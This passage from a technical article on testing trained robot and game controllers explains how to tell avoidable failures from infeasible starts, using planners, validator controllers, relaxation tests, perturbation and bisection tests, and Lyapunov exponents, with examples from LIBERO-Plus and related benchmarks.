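A search that finds no plan proves a start infeasible only if it has covered every state reachable from it. The Lava grids are small enough to search completely. In a separate comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search and a plain breadth-first search both found 3,062 tasks solvable and 6,938 infeasible, with no timeouts.

In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, AIProbe's search labeled 817 tasks infeasible and ran out of time on 7,711. Breadth-first search established that only 20 were infeasible and ran out of time on 8,569. AIProbe tries a limited number of random sequences to a limited depth, so it can finish without finding a plan even when one exists. Most of its 817 infeasible labels are therefore unconfirmed. Whether the timed-out tasks are feasible is unknown, so a tester should report them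 separately from both kinds of error.

Mehta and colleagues left out *Bipedal Walker*, the two-legged robot from the first section, because their planner needs a deterministic simulator and they do not consider its physics engine fully deterministic. Other researchers treat it as deterministic once the terrain and starting forces are fixed. A replay test would show whether a particular installation is deterministic under those conditions.

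Finding a plan is stronger evidence, but the planner may have used information that the controller lacks. For example, a robot might face two doors, one of them locked, with time to try only one and a camera that can't show which is locked. A planner that can rewind the simulator tries both doors and finds a solution wherever the lock is, so both versions of the start are solvable. A controller that relies on the camera must behave the same way in both versions, so it will fail in one of them however long it trains.

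By Steinmetz and colleagues' definition, that failure is still a bug, since some controller would have gone through the other door. The label is useful only if the developer remembers that the robot lacked information, because it needs a better sensor. Some of the defective agents in the table may have failed for the same reason. In cooperative navigation, for example, the agents with a missing input could not observe each other's positions.

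Planners can also exploit knowledge of the future. If the simulator's traffic follows a fixed seed, a plan can steer into a gap that no driver could have expected to open. A tester can guard against this by running the plan, or better, a controller that reacts to what it observes, under several seeds.

### A second trained controller

Where search is too slow, another controller can supply the better solution. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared tools that automatically generate many test scenarios to make a controller fail. One test bed was CARLA, where 66 numbers define a scenario, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Checking each scenario's feasibility by hand would have been impractical, so they counted a failure only if an independently trained controller, the validator, succeeded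 in the same scenario.

| Environment | Failure rate of the tested controller | Failure rate of the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: an underpowered car must swing its way up a hill | 1.1% | 0% |
| *Bipedal Walker* | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

These rates come from random scenarios and allow a rough estimate of how many failures were avoidable. If both controllers faced the same scenarios, at most 2.5% of the CARLA scenarios were infeasible, because the validator completed the rest. The tested controller failed in 7.2%, so at least 4.7 percentage points, or 65% of its failures, were avoidable. In the other two environments, all of its failures were avoidable.

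The same figures show how many genuine faults the check could miss. If every CARLA scenario was feasible, and the validator failed only where the tested controller also failed, then the check threw out 35% of the genuine faults (2.5 ÷ 7.2). Kang and colleagues are right to call their strategy conservative, because it avoids wrongly blaming the controller but misses some faults.

The check probably tends to miss faults that both controllers share. Two controllers that learned in the same simulator, from similar scenarios, may both have seen very few vehicles approaching from behind a parked lorry. Both would then crash in that situation, and the check would discard the scenario as invalid. A low failure rate on random scenarios offers little protection, because the testing tools are designed to find unusual ones. Shared weaknesses are less likely when the validator has different training data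 and methods. Kang and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for the validator in Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker.

CARLA's flaky tests cause a further problem. If the traffic unfolds differently in the validator's run, the validator may succeed because its situation was easier, and the tested controller might also have succeeded on another try. A careful tester would run both controllers several times from the same start and compare their success rates.

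A second controller has an advantage over a planner if it receives the same observations as the tested controller, because it can't use hidden information. If it succeeds reliably under varied seeds, the tester knows that the information was sufficient, not just the available actions.

### Earlier versions of the same controller

Developers usually save copies of a controller during training, so they already have other controllers to try from the same start. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses these copies as oracles for planning puzzles. If any earlier copy does better from a start than the final version, the final version has a bug at that start.

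An earlier version can help even if it never reaches the goal, because it may handle part of the task better than the final version, so their method can switch back and forth between versions during one run. Suppose an early version of the walker's controller can step over the block but stumbles on the flat ground beyond it, while the final version walks well but trips at the block. If the early version runs until the walker has cleared the block and the final version then takes over, the walker reaches the end, which shows that the start is solvable.

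In experiments by Sievers and colleagues, these oracles alone were competitive with the best existing ones, and combining them with other oracles gave the best results. This makes sense because all the copies share a design, a training process and probably many blind spots. If no copy ever learned to lift a foot high enough, comparing them won't uncover the missing skill.

When a single earlier copy succeeds, it shows that the same network, with the same inputs, could once handle this start and lost the ability in later training. A planner could not have shown this. The developer might go back to the earlier copy or keep such starts in the training data. A success that required switching between copies is harder to interpret, because the switching procedure may have used information that no single copy has.

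Even the final version of the controller can serve as the comparison. The "lookahead" oracle of Steinmetz and colleagues tries every sequence of up to two actions from the start, then runs the controller from each resulting position. If the controller reaches the goal from any of them, the start was solvable. In the six kinds of puzzle where all failures were avoidable, this method confirmed between 20% and 98% of the failures as avoidable, depending on the puzzle. In Transport, which had the highest share, the controller was usually only one or two moves away from a position it could solve.

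### Failing an easier start

A tester can sometimes show that a start is solvable without solving it. If the walker clears a 22 cm block from 2.00 m but trips over a 20 cm block at the same distance, the movements that cleared the higher block would have cleared the lower one. The lower block was therefore passable, and the controller caused the failure.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, turned this idea into a general test. They call start t a relaxation of start s if every controller that handles s has a counterpart that does at least as well from t. More exactly, whenever the first controller succeeds from s under some random seed, the counterpart must succeed from t under the same seed. Write P(s) for the probability that the tested controller fails from s, and P∗(s) for the lowest failure probability that any controller could achieve. Since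 t is easier, P∗(t) ≤ P∗(s), and no controller can beat the optimum, so P∗(s) ≤ P(s). If the tested controller fails more often from the easier start, then P(s) < P(t), and together:

P∗(t) ≤ P∗(s) ≤ P(s) < P(t)

The controller fails from start t more often than it has to, which makes t a bug. If nothing is random, one success from start s and one failure from t are enough to show this.

Eniser and colleagues tested this in three environments. On a simulated highway, they made a start easier by removing a car ahead of the controller's car. In a moon-landing game, they lowered the ground, which gives the lander more time, and in *Bipedal Walker*, they smoothed the terrain. To check a failure, they tried up to 500 harder starts, each made with one change such as adding a car, and looked for one from which the controller did better. The changes had to be small, because a controller that fails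 from one start is unlikely to succeed from a much harder one.

The highway was simple enough that the exact number of faulty starts could be calculated, and it averaged 588.7 per test session. The relaxation test reported 553.2, or 94% as many. In the moon-landing game, a search showed that at least half of the controller's failures were unavoidable, so a tester who treated every crash as a fault would have counted at least twice as many faults as there really were.

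The 94% figure probably overstates the method's performance. Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and reported a bug as soon as one harder variant had a lower estimate. If a controller fails half the time from both starts, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With up to 500 variants, at least one will almost certainly have a lower estimate by chance. The proof applies to true probabilities, not estimates, and the researchers leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

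A faster version of the test fixes the random seed and compares single runs. It found 71.2 faults on the highway, against 79.8 by exact calculation. This version can mislabel a decision as a fault, because a decision that leads to a crash under one seed may still be the best choice overall. For example, staying in lane isn't a mistake just because the next lane happened to stay empty. In the moon-landing game, though, 98% of the faults found this way were also faults in the comparison over 50 runs.

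The test also depends on the tester being right about which start is easier. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), an article about a general tool for testing trained controllers, applies the method to CartPole, where a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. It treats a start as easier if the pole is closer to vertical, and reports over 100 cases in which the controller kept the more tilted pole upright but dropped the less tilted one. A smaller tilt isn't always easier, because if the pole is already swinging back towards vertical, a larger tilt gives the cart more time to catch it. A deterministic test only requires the less tilted start to be solvable, which is likely for a pole that is almost upright.

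In formal planning problems, a program can work out which starts are easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, found that automatic tests based on such comparisons confirmed bugs much faster than search did, and that combining the two was almost always best. One kind of test uses a known solution cost from one start to limit what the solution from another should cost. For example, in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024), if one start has a solution of cost 5 and solving from another costs at least 2 less, the second has a solution of cost 3 or less. A controller whose solution from the second start costs more than 3 is at fault, even though nobody has planned a route from there.

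A relaxation test can find a fault only if the controller succeeds from a slightly harder start than the one it failed from. A walker that can't step over blocks at all will trip over both the 22 cm block and the 20 cm block, so the test finds no fault. The test is therefore good at finding isolated failures among successes but nearly useless for detecting a skill that is missing altogether.

### Starts that are broken from the beginning

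All of these methods assume that the simulator has loaded the scenario the designer intended. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, audited seven benchmarks for robot-arm controllers that act on camera images and written instructions. They found 22 bugs, this time in the benchmarks themselves. Three of these produced invalid starts:

- In LIBERO-PRO, a kitchen replaced a living room, but the software loaded the objects' old positions. The objects began in mid-air, fell and bounced off the table, so the robot couldn't complete the task.
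- In RoboCasa, the counter that objects should come from and the counter they should go to could be the same one. The task then counted as a success before the robot moved. Once the researchers had replaced such starts, the success rate of the controller they tested fell from 20% to 0%.
- In RoboDojo, the robot had to put the remaining objects from a table into a drawer, but the table held no such objects.

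Other errors had the same effect as an infeasible start. LIBERO-PRO took some instructions from old file names, so a controller might be told to turn on a stove that the success check required to be off. After Chen and colleagues corrected the instructions, one controller's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. A developer who trusted the first figure would have looked for a missing skill that the controller largely had. On the same benchmark's tests with moved objects, the fixes changed this controller's success rate by at most five percentage points. These bugs therefore probably do not explain the weakness, described in the first section, that Zhou and colleagues found when they moved the target object.

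Checking for setup errors takes little time compared with running a planner for an hour. The tester can load the start, run the simulator briefly while the robot stands still, and see whether anything falls. They can also check that every object in the instruction exists, that the success check doesn't already pass, and that the controller receives the right instruction.

Whether a start is feasible also depends on the simulator's physics. In RoboTwin, another of the audited benchmarks, a fan weighed 10 g, and a robot could lift it by its edge. At a more realistic 600 g, the fan slipped out of the same grip. A solution found in simulation proves only that the start is solvable in that simulator, so a tester who cares about real robots also has to check the masses, friction and motor limits.

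### How far the fault extends

Once a tester has a valid start and a better solution from that start, the controller is at fault for that failure. The formal definition applies to each start separately, so it doesn't distinguish an isolated slip from a skill the controller never learned.

Steinmetz and colleagues grouped faulty starts into regions, placing two starts in the same region if a chain of single moves connected them through faulty starts only. In a block-stacking puzzle, about 116 failed starts per problem fell into roughly eight regions on average. These failures were mostly clustered, although the sampling method encouraged clustering by taking short random walks from starts it had already collected. The pole that falls from a small tilt but stays up from a larger one differs because a success lies very close to the failure.

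If a second controller clears the block from 2.00 m, the walker's 100 falls from there were avoidable. But the tester still doesn't know whether the original controller would also fall from other distances, such as 2.03 m or 3.00 m.

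## What happens when the start is moved slightly?

A perturbation test is the easiest way to find out whether the walker also falls from other starts. It is a set of runs from starts that differ from the failing one by small, controlled amounts.

A controller trained from only one start may have learned very little. Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, point out that in a fully deterministic environment, the best controller can be just a single path from start to goal. They also cite earlier perturbation tests in which controllers for standard MuJoCo tasks proved fragile.

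### Designing the test

The best variables to move are those that would differ in real use, such as the walker's distance from the block, its knee angles and its forward speed. It makes sense to move each variable alone first, to see which ones the outcome depends on. Moving them all together by the same amounts can then reveal harmful combinations, though a failure in that test has several possible causes.

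The size of the shift should come from the task. If a technician can place the walker only to within 1 cm of a mark, or its distance sensor can be wrong by 1 cm, a controller that works at 2.01 m but not at 2.00 m is unreliable in practice. Without such a tolerance, the benchmark can supply a scale. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) shifts a robot arm's hand in units of 2.57 cm or 3.94°, based on the spacing between the 50 starts that LIBERO supplies for each task. It tests shifts of two, four and eight units, so even the smallest could move the hand by about 5 cm. By contrast, *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) moves objects by at most 2 cm in each horizontal direction.

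Testing several sizes of change is safer than testing one, because a single size could show almost no effect or a large drop in success. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed eleven features of a simulated robot's hardware and set-up, each at five levels. For example, they moved the robot's base by 1 cm and 2° at the lowest level and by 15 cm and 25° at the highest. Across eight controllers and all the changes, average success fell from 93.2% with no changes to 91.4% at the first level, 84.5% at the second and 50.9% at the fifth.

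One run from each start is enough in a deterministic simulator, so extra runs should go to new starts. Each start needs several runs if the simulator can give different results from the same start.

A shifted start must also be physically possible. Sliding the walker 1 cm along level ground is harmless, but changing its knee angle without adjusting the height of its body leaves the foot in the air or inside the ground. *ManiUnit* (2026), a benchmark of robot handling skills, rejects a shifted start if it causes an unintended collision, breaks the robot's grip on an object or displaces the contents of a container it holds. The tester should report how many starts such checks reject, because the results apply only to the starts that remain.

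A task may be impossible even from a valid start. To check whether the task was still solvable after they shifted the robot's base, Cui and colleagues wrote a scripted controller that follows the path of a human demonstration and corrects itself at every step. With it, they confirmed that 26 of 40 groups of shifts were solvable. At least one of the tested controllers solved 13 of the other 14, so the scripted controller's failures were poor evidence that the task was impossible.

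Recording only success or failure misses changes in how the controller moves. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that changes to the robot's start or the camera could substantially alter a controller's movements even in runs that still succeeded. For the walker, the tester could also record how far the foot clears the block. If a 1 cm shift in the start cuts the clearance from 4 cm to 2 mm, the controller is close to failing.

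### Forty starts within a centimetre

Suppose the tester draws 40 distances at random between 1.99 m and 2.01 m, runs the walker once from each and sorts the results by distance. The tester doesn't count the original fall at 2.00 m among the 40, having chosen that start because the walker fell from it.

If the walker falls all 40 times, the binomial bound from the section on replay puts the share of successful starts in this range below about 7% (1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072). Bad luck in the exact starting position is then an unlikely explanation. A missing skill would produce this result, but so would a block that no controller could clear. The walker may also be sensitive to another variable, such as its knee angle, or to changes in distance larger than a centimetre. In the first section's example, it clears the block from 2.03 m, which is outside the range of this test.

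If the walker succeeds 38 times, the same kind of bound puts the share of successful starts above 85%. The walker can evidently step over this block, so a missing skill is the wrong diagnosis for this approach. If the two failures are at 1.9996 m and 2.0003 m, the controller probably fails in a single range about a millimetre wide around the original start. If they are several millimetres from the original start, there is more than one such range, and others may lie between the tested distances.

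Now suppose the walker succeeds 21 times. If all the failures came from the shorter distances and all the successes from the longer ones, the sorted results would form two unbroken stretches with one boundary between them. The walker would then be sensitive only near that boundary. If successes and failures are interleaved, there are many more stretches. For 21 successes and 19 failures in random order, the expected number is

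1 + (2 × 21 × 19) / 40 ≈ 21

A count near 21 means that knowing the distance to within half a millimetre, the average gap between tested starts, hardly helps to predict the outcome. The tester should then replay some of the starts. If each start repeats its own result, the outcome depends on tiny differences in the start. If a start gives different results, the test is flaky. Interleaving does not show how fast nearby runs separate. Testers measure that with a Lyapunov exponent.

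Testing starts over a wider radius could change any of these interpretations. Suppose the walker covers 60 cm per stride once it moves steadily. Moving the start back by a full stride puts the foot down in about the same place relative to the block, so starts spread over 60 cm include every landing position. If all 40 starts within a centimetre of 2.00 m end in falls but 30 of 40 succeed over the wider range, the walker has the skill and 2.00 m lies in a band of bad landing positions. If 38 of 40 succeed within a centimetre but only 4 of 40 do over the wider range, the walker clears the block only from a narrow band of landing positions and largely lacks the skill.

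### Finding the failure boundary

A tester who has one failing start and one passing start can use bisection to find a point between them where the outcome changes. The tester runs the controller from the midpoint, keeps the half that still has a failure at one end and a success at the other, and repeats. If the walker falls from 2.00 m and succeeds from 2.03 m, the first run starts at 2.015 m. Five runs narrow the 30 mm gap to 0.94 mm, whereas trying every millimetre in between would take 29 runs.

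Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied this idea to a neural network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. Their tool begins with two similar starts from which the network succeeds. It makes both harder in up to three steps at a time, by moving the car away from the lane's centre, speeding it up or turning it away from the road's direction. It then searches these steps by bisection for a pair in which the network succeeds from one start and fails from the other. Every start must have the car inside its lane, at no more than 30 km/h and within 20° of the road's direction. Retraining the network on an expert's driving from the failing starts raised its success rate on new tracks by up to three times on average.

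The two starts in a pair can differ by up to 0.4 m, 3 km/h and 7.2°, so a pair does not show that the network is sensitive to tiny changes. Any controller that succeeds from some starts and fails from others has a failure boundary, even one that lacks a skill and succeeds only where the task is easy.

Bisection misleads when the outcome changes more than once. Suppose the walker falls from every start between 2.000 m and 2.008 m, clears the block up to 2.013 m, falls again up to 2.022 m and clears it beyond that. The search tries 2.015 m, where the walker falls, then 2.0225 m, where it succeeds, and converges on the change at 2.022 m. The tester might conclude that the walker falls from every shorter distance and miss the successes between 2.008 m and 2.013 m. Biagiola and Tonella tested whether starts become harder as the changes accumulate and found an overall upward trend. They note that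 the search can still return a boundary pair where this order does not hold, but a trend does not rule out other boundaries.

Researchers who study dynamical systems have a way to measure how irregular a boundary is. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) counts a start as uncertain if starts within a small distance ε of it lead to different outcomes. The share of uncertain starts follows a power law:

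f(ε) ∝ ε^α

For a smooth boundary, α = 1, so placing the walker ten times more precisely cuts the number of uncertain starts tenfold. A fractal boundary, which has further detail at every magnification, has an α below 1. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) calculates that with α = 0.1, the same tenfold cut requires placing the walker ten billion times more precisely.

Walking can produce such boundaries. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (2014) examines a very simple two-legged model that walks without motors. The starts from which it keeps walking form a thin, fractal-like set, whose shape is closely related to the instability of standing upright. A controller that actively balances might smooth the boundary, so the tester has to check, for example by running many pairs of starts 10 mm apart, then 1 mm, then 0.1 mm. If the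 share of pairs with different outcomes falls about tenfold at the later steps, the boundary is smooth at that scale, although there may be several such boundaries. If the share barely falls, there is no single boundary for bisection to find.

When outcomes are noisy, fitting a probability curve can work better than bisection. *ROBOGATE* (2026) did this for 20,000 simulated runs of a robot arm, with friction μ and object mass m as the variables:

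log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁μ + β₂m + β₃μm

Here P is the probability of success, and the boundary is where P = 0.5. To succeed at least half the time, the arm needed a friction coefficient above 0.43 with a 0.1 kg object and above 0.62 with a 1 kg object. The same method works for distances and speeds. But the formula can only produce a smooth boundary, so it would average over small pockets of success or failure.

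### LIBERO-Plus and changed arm poses

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested robot-arm controllers that act on camera images and written instructions. They varied seven factors in LIBERO's 40 tasks: the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the camera view, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the wording of the instruction. From 14,000 candidate variants, they removed those that all or most of their test controllers solved, which left 10,030. In 1,550 of these, the arm starts with its joint angles shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, or about 6° to 29°).

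OpenVLA, an openly available controller, succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary LIBERO runs but only 3.5% of runs with a changed arm pose. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 31.9%. Removing the easier variants lowered the changed-pose scores somewhat, but it probably explains only a small part of the fall, since the two controllers scored just 4.1% and 37.2% on changed poses in Fei and colleagues' preliminary study.

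Later controllers have done much better. The table shows their success on changed arm poses and the data used to adapt them to the benchmark.

| Controller | Success | Adaptation data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3.5% | LIBERO | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 31.9% | LIBERO | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | 30.3% | LIBERO, plus over 20,000 varied runs without changed arm poses | Fei and colleagues |
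| ABot-M0 | 60.8% | LIBERO | Ma and colleagues |
| Leap-VLA | 68.4% | LIBERO | Its developers |
| π0.5 | 73.6% | LIBERO | CogACT2's developers |
| ΔWAM | 96.2% | "Official demonstrations" | Its developers |

The 60.8% comes from *RoboSeed*, in which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it without further training. The controller succeeded from 942 of the 1,550 changed poses. They ran each variant once, so they could not measure how repeatable the outcomes were, but 101 variants from the whole benchmark accidentally had duplicate results, and in three cases the duplicates disagreed. *Leap-VLA* (2026) also trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, and *CogACT2* (2026) lists π0.5 among the controllers fine-tuned on LIBERO.

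The controller that scored 96.2% apparently met changed arm poses for the first time in the test. *ΔWAM* (2026) first adapted a video-prediction model on 100 hours of robot video and then trained the controller on "official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's or those that Fei and colleagues collected. Its score of 60.9% on changed camera views suggests LIBERO's, because the retrained OpenVLA-OFT reached 92.8% on those views. Neither set of demonstrations contains changed arm poses. Before training the controller, the developers used a second video model to predict how small changes to each demonstrated action would alter the scene. The training then gave extra weight to errors in predicting those effects, which may have helped the controller cope with unfamiliar poses.

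ΔWAM's results are also inconsistent. Its seven category scores, weighted by the number of variants, average 82.8%, but the paper reports a total of 87.8%, a difference of about 500 runs. One of the published figures must be wrong, though an error in the arm-pose score alone couldn't explain the difference, because only 59 arm-pose runs failed.

Comparisons between papers are also uncertain because differences in the trained copy or the test set-up can evidently matter as much as differences between controllers. ΔWAM's comparison table lists an older controller, π0, at 6.0% on changed arm poses and a rerun of it at 40.8%.

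### Memorised motions, a missing skill or too large a shift?

Fei and colleagues conclude that some controllers repeat memorised movements instead of relying on visual feedback. Their best evidence comes from changing the goal. When they asked for the butter, for example, the arm still picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. Success also fell significantly when they moved the target object.

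The controllers still depended on their camera images, because success fell almost to zero when the experimenters replaced all the images with black frames. Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT kept its 97% success rate on one group of tasks even when they fully corrupted the arm position reported to it. It seems to locate its arm by sight, so a changed pose gives it unfamiliar images. The evidence fits a memorised link between familiar images and familiar movements better than a memorised path.

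A good score on changed arm poses doesn't rule out memorisation. X-VLA, which scores 89.7% on them in ΔWAM's table, commands absolute hand positions, while many other controllers command movements relative to the hand's current position. A memorised list of absolute positions would bring the arm back to its usual path from many poses, but it would miss an object that had moved. ΔWAM scores 58.4% on changed object layouts, below OpenVLA-OFT's 74.2%.

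OpenVLA's failures fit the description of a missing skill because it failed from a broad range of starts that another controller could solve. OpenVLA failed from 96.5% of the changed poses and ΔWAM from 3.8%, so OpenVLA failed where ΔWAM succeeded in at least 92.7% of them. The same calculation with X-VLA's score gives at least 86%. OpenVLA usually completes the same tasks from the ordinary pose, so it can grasp and place objects. The skill it lacks is probably reaching the object from an unfamiliar pose.

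Many of the shifts in LIBERO-Plus are large. If a joint is half a metre from the hand, turning it by 0.1 radians moves the hand about 5 cm, and turning it by 0.5 radians moves the hand about 25 cm. Smaller shifts might give quite different results. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), moving the camera before the run began cut X-VLA's success rate from 68.2% to 1.3%, but a quarter of that shift cut it only to 36.0%. LIBERO-Plus therefore measures how far from its usual start a controller can still succeed. It provides little evidence about whether a shift of a millimetre or a fraction of a degree would change the outcome.

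### Using the same starts in every condition

To compare two controllers or two kinds of perturbation, a tester should use the same starts for both. Suppose a retrained walker succeeds from 27 of 40 starts and the old one from 21. If the two sets of starts were drawn separately, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. If both controllers were given the same starts, and the new one succeeded from the old one's 21 and six more, a result this one-sided would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Using the same starts removes the variation that comes from some starts being harder than others.

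Matched starts also show changes that cancel out in the totals. The same six extra successes could come from 15 starts that went from failure to success and 9 that went from success to failure, in which case retraining changed the controller's behaviour a great deal without clearly improving it. In LIBERO-MAX, a change partway through the task barely affected one controller's success rate, which went from 72.5% to 72.6%, but 66 of the 1,000 cases turned from success to failure and 67 from failure to success.

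*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new controller with a baseline on matched LIBERO-Plus variants. Among the variants that changed the arm's pose, 45 were solved only by the new controller and 10 only by the baseline. If the two controllers were equally good and the variants were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. But variants of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In Cui and colleagues' data, allowing for this widened the uncertainty range of one average by a factor of about twelve.

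Sawada and Kasahara used matching to study combined perturbations. They chose ten starts for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks and assigned each of the 400 cases a fixed change for each of six factors: camera, lighting, the hand's starting pose, image quality, command execution and instruction wording. They ran every case seven times, once with each change alone and once with all six together. They did this at three levels of severity for six controllers.

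Two kinds of reversal are possible. In an emergent failure, the controller copes with each change alone but fails when they occur together. In a compensated success, it fails with at least one change alone but succeeds with all six. If Rₑ and R_c are the shares of cases with each reversal, then:

success with all six together − share of cases that pass all six separately = R_c − Rₑ

The two reversals can therefore cancel out. OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes at the middle level, so the two success rates differed by only one case, although 27% of the outcomes had changed. The controller VLA-JEPA had the largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5% at the middle level. At the mildest level, it failed 52 cases with all six changes together, and 39 of those were emergent failures, which testing one factor at a time would not have revealed.

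Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because three of the controllers, including VLA-JEPA, use random numbers to choose their actions. A controller that succeeds in 95% of runs regardless of the perturbation would pass all six separate tests only 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and its outcome would appear to change in 29% of cases even if the perturbations did not interact. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the test for these controllers with new seeds and found that the rate of each reversal moved by less than three percentage points. Pure chance would give similarly stable rates, so checking whether the same cases reversed again would be more informative.

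Their results for OpenVLA-OFT are stronger evidence, because it is not one of the three. But a controller that is sensitive to small changes has six chances to fail in the separate tests and only one in the combined test. OpenVLA-OFT's compensated successes may therefore come from that sensitivity rather than from perturbations cancelling each other out.

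## How does a controller make a simulation sensitive to its start?

A perturbation test might show that the walker clears the block from 2.0000 m and falls from 2.0001 m, but not how the 0.1 mm difference led to the fall. In a closed loop, the controller helps that difference grow, because it chooses every action from a state that already differs slightly between the two runs.

Suppose the controller observes the full state, and let δₜ be the difference between the two runs at step t. While the difference is small,

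δₜ₊₁ ≈ (A + BK) δₜ

A is the effect of the current state on the next one if the action stays the same, B is the effect of the action, and K is how strongly the controller's action responds to the state. All three can change from step to step. In a one-dimensional case with A = 1 and B = 1, the difference between two runs stays the same if the controller ignores the state (K = 0). With K = −0.5, the difference halves at every step. With K = −2.1, the controller corrects in the right direction but overshoots, so the difference changes sign and grows in size by 10% at every step.

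### Feedback, contacts and near-ties

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives a simple example of feedback that amplifies errors. The controller multiplies the state by θ, and the result, limited to the range −1 to 1, becomes the next state. If θ = 1.1, a run that starts at exactly 0 stays there forever, but a run that starts at 0.0001 reaches the limit after 97 steps. With θ = 0.9, the same difference would shrink toward zero.

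A controller can learn such feedback from good examples. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied controllers that learn only from an expert's recorded runs. They constructed tasks in which disturbances die out quickly, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. They proved that any smooth, deterministic imitator can nevertheless make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. This happens because the recordings fit two different systems, and feedback that imitates the expert well in one destabilises the other. When they simulated such a task, sending zero or random commands gave larger errors than the learned controllers at first, but smaller errors than all of them by the end. These tasks are a worst case, and they also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem.

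Contacts can magnify a difference within a single step. If the walker's toe passes just above the block in one run and clips it in the other, the two runs continue under different forces. *PhysLDM* (2026) shows this without a controller, in simulated drops of soft, metre-sized objects. Nearly identical runs matched until the object hit the ground, then separated because a microscopic change determined which corner landed first. But contacts can also remove differences. In *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial on systems with sudden changes such as impacts, balls fall onto a slope from slightly different positions and slide along it without bouncing. After landing, they differ only in position along the slope, because the impact has removed the difference perpendicular to it.

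Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) note in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* that a controller that always takes the highest-scoring action is a step function of the state. In a near-tie, where two actions score almost equally, a tiny change in the state can therefore switch the controller to a completely different action. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a controller to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle. With measurement errors of up to 0.1, the vehicle passed on the left from a sideways position of 0.15 and on the right from −0.15, but crashed from 0. Near the centre line, each new measurement could place the vehicle on the other side, so the controller kept switching direction until the vehicle hit the obstacle.

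### Measuring the growth

The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical runs move apart:

λ₁ = lim(t→∞) lim(|δ₀|→0) (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

The inner limit keeps the difference small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and the outer limit averages over a long run. Until it becomes large, the difference grows approximately as |δₜ| ≈ |δ₀| e^(λ₁t). A difference of 0.0001 therefore reaches 1 after ln(10,000)/λ₁ ≈ 9.2/λ₁ steps, or 92 steps when λ₁ is 0.1 per step. Placing the walker ten times more precisely would delay this by only 23 steps (ln 10 / 0.1).

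A system with N state variables has N exponents, one for each independent direction in which two runs can differ. Their sum is the rate at which the volume of a small cloud of starts grows or shrinks. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify systems by these two quantities:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Class | Nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|
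| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate exponentially, and the cloud grows in volume |

An exponent of zero means that differences neither grow nor shrink exponentially. The table is a working rule, because the signs alone don't prove chaos. Wang and colleagues point out that a system balanced at an unstable point can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. One example is a pole standing exactly upright on a hinge with friction. Any small difference grows and decides which way the pole falls, but the rest of its motion is predictable.

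To estimate the exponents of a trained controller, Young and Pugeault used a standard method from 1980:

1. Choose a start. For each state variable, make a copy of the start that differs by 0.0001 in that variable alone.
2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps, with the controller choosing the actions in each.
3. Measure how each copy now differs from the original. These differences are the perturbation vectors.
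4. Orthonormalise the vectors. This means keeping the direction of the first, removing from the second any part that points the same way, and so on, then setting them all back to their original length. Record how much each one had grown before the rescaling.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run reaches 1,000 steps.
6. For each direction, add up the logarithms of the growth factors and divide by 1,000. The largest result is the estimate of λ₁.
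7. Average the estimates over 20 starts.

If the fastest-growing vector becomes 2.7 times longer every 10 steps, λ₁ is about ln(2.7)/10 ≈ 0.1. Without step 4, all the vectors would soon point in the direction of fastest growth. They would also stop growing once the runs were as far apart as the system allows. If growth stopped at size 1, a single comparison over 1,000 steps would estimate λ₁ as 9.2/1,000 ≈ 0.009, less than a tenth of the true rate.

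The method needs a deterministic simulator, because any randomness would add to the measured growth.

### Chaos in trained controllers

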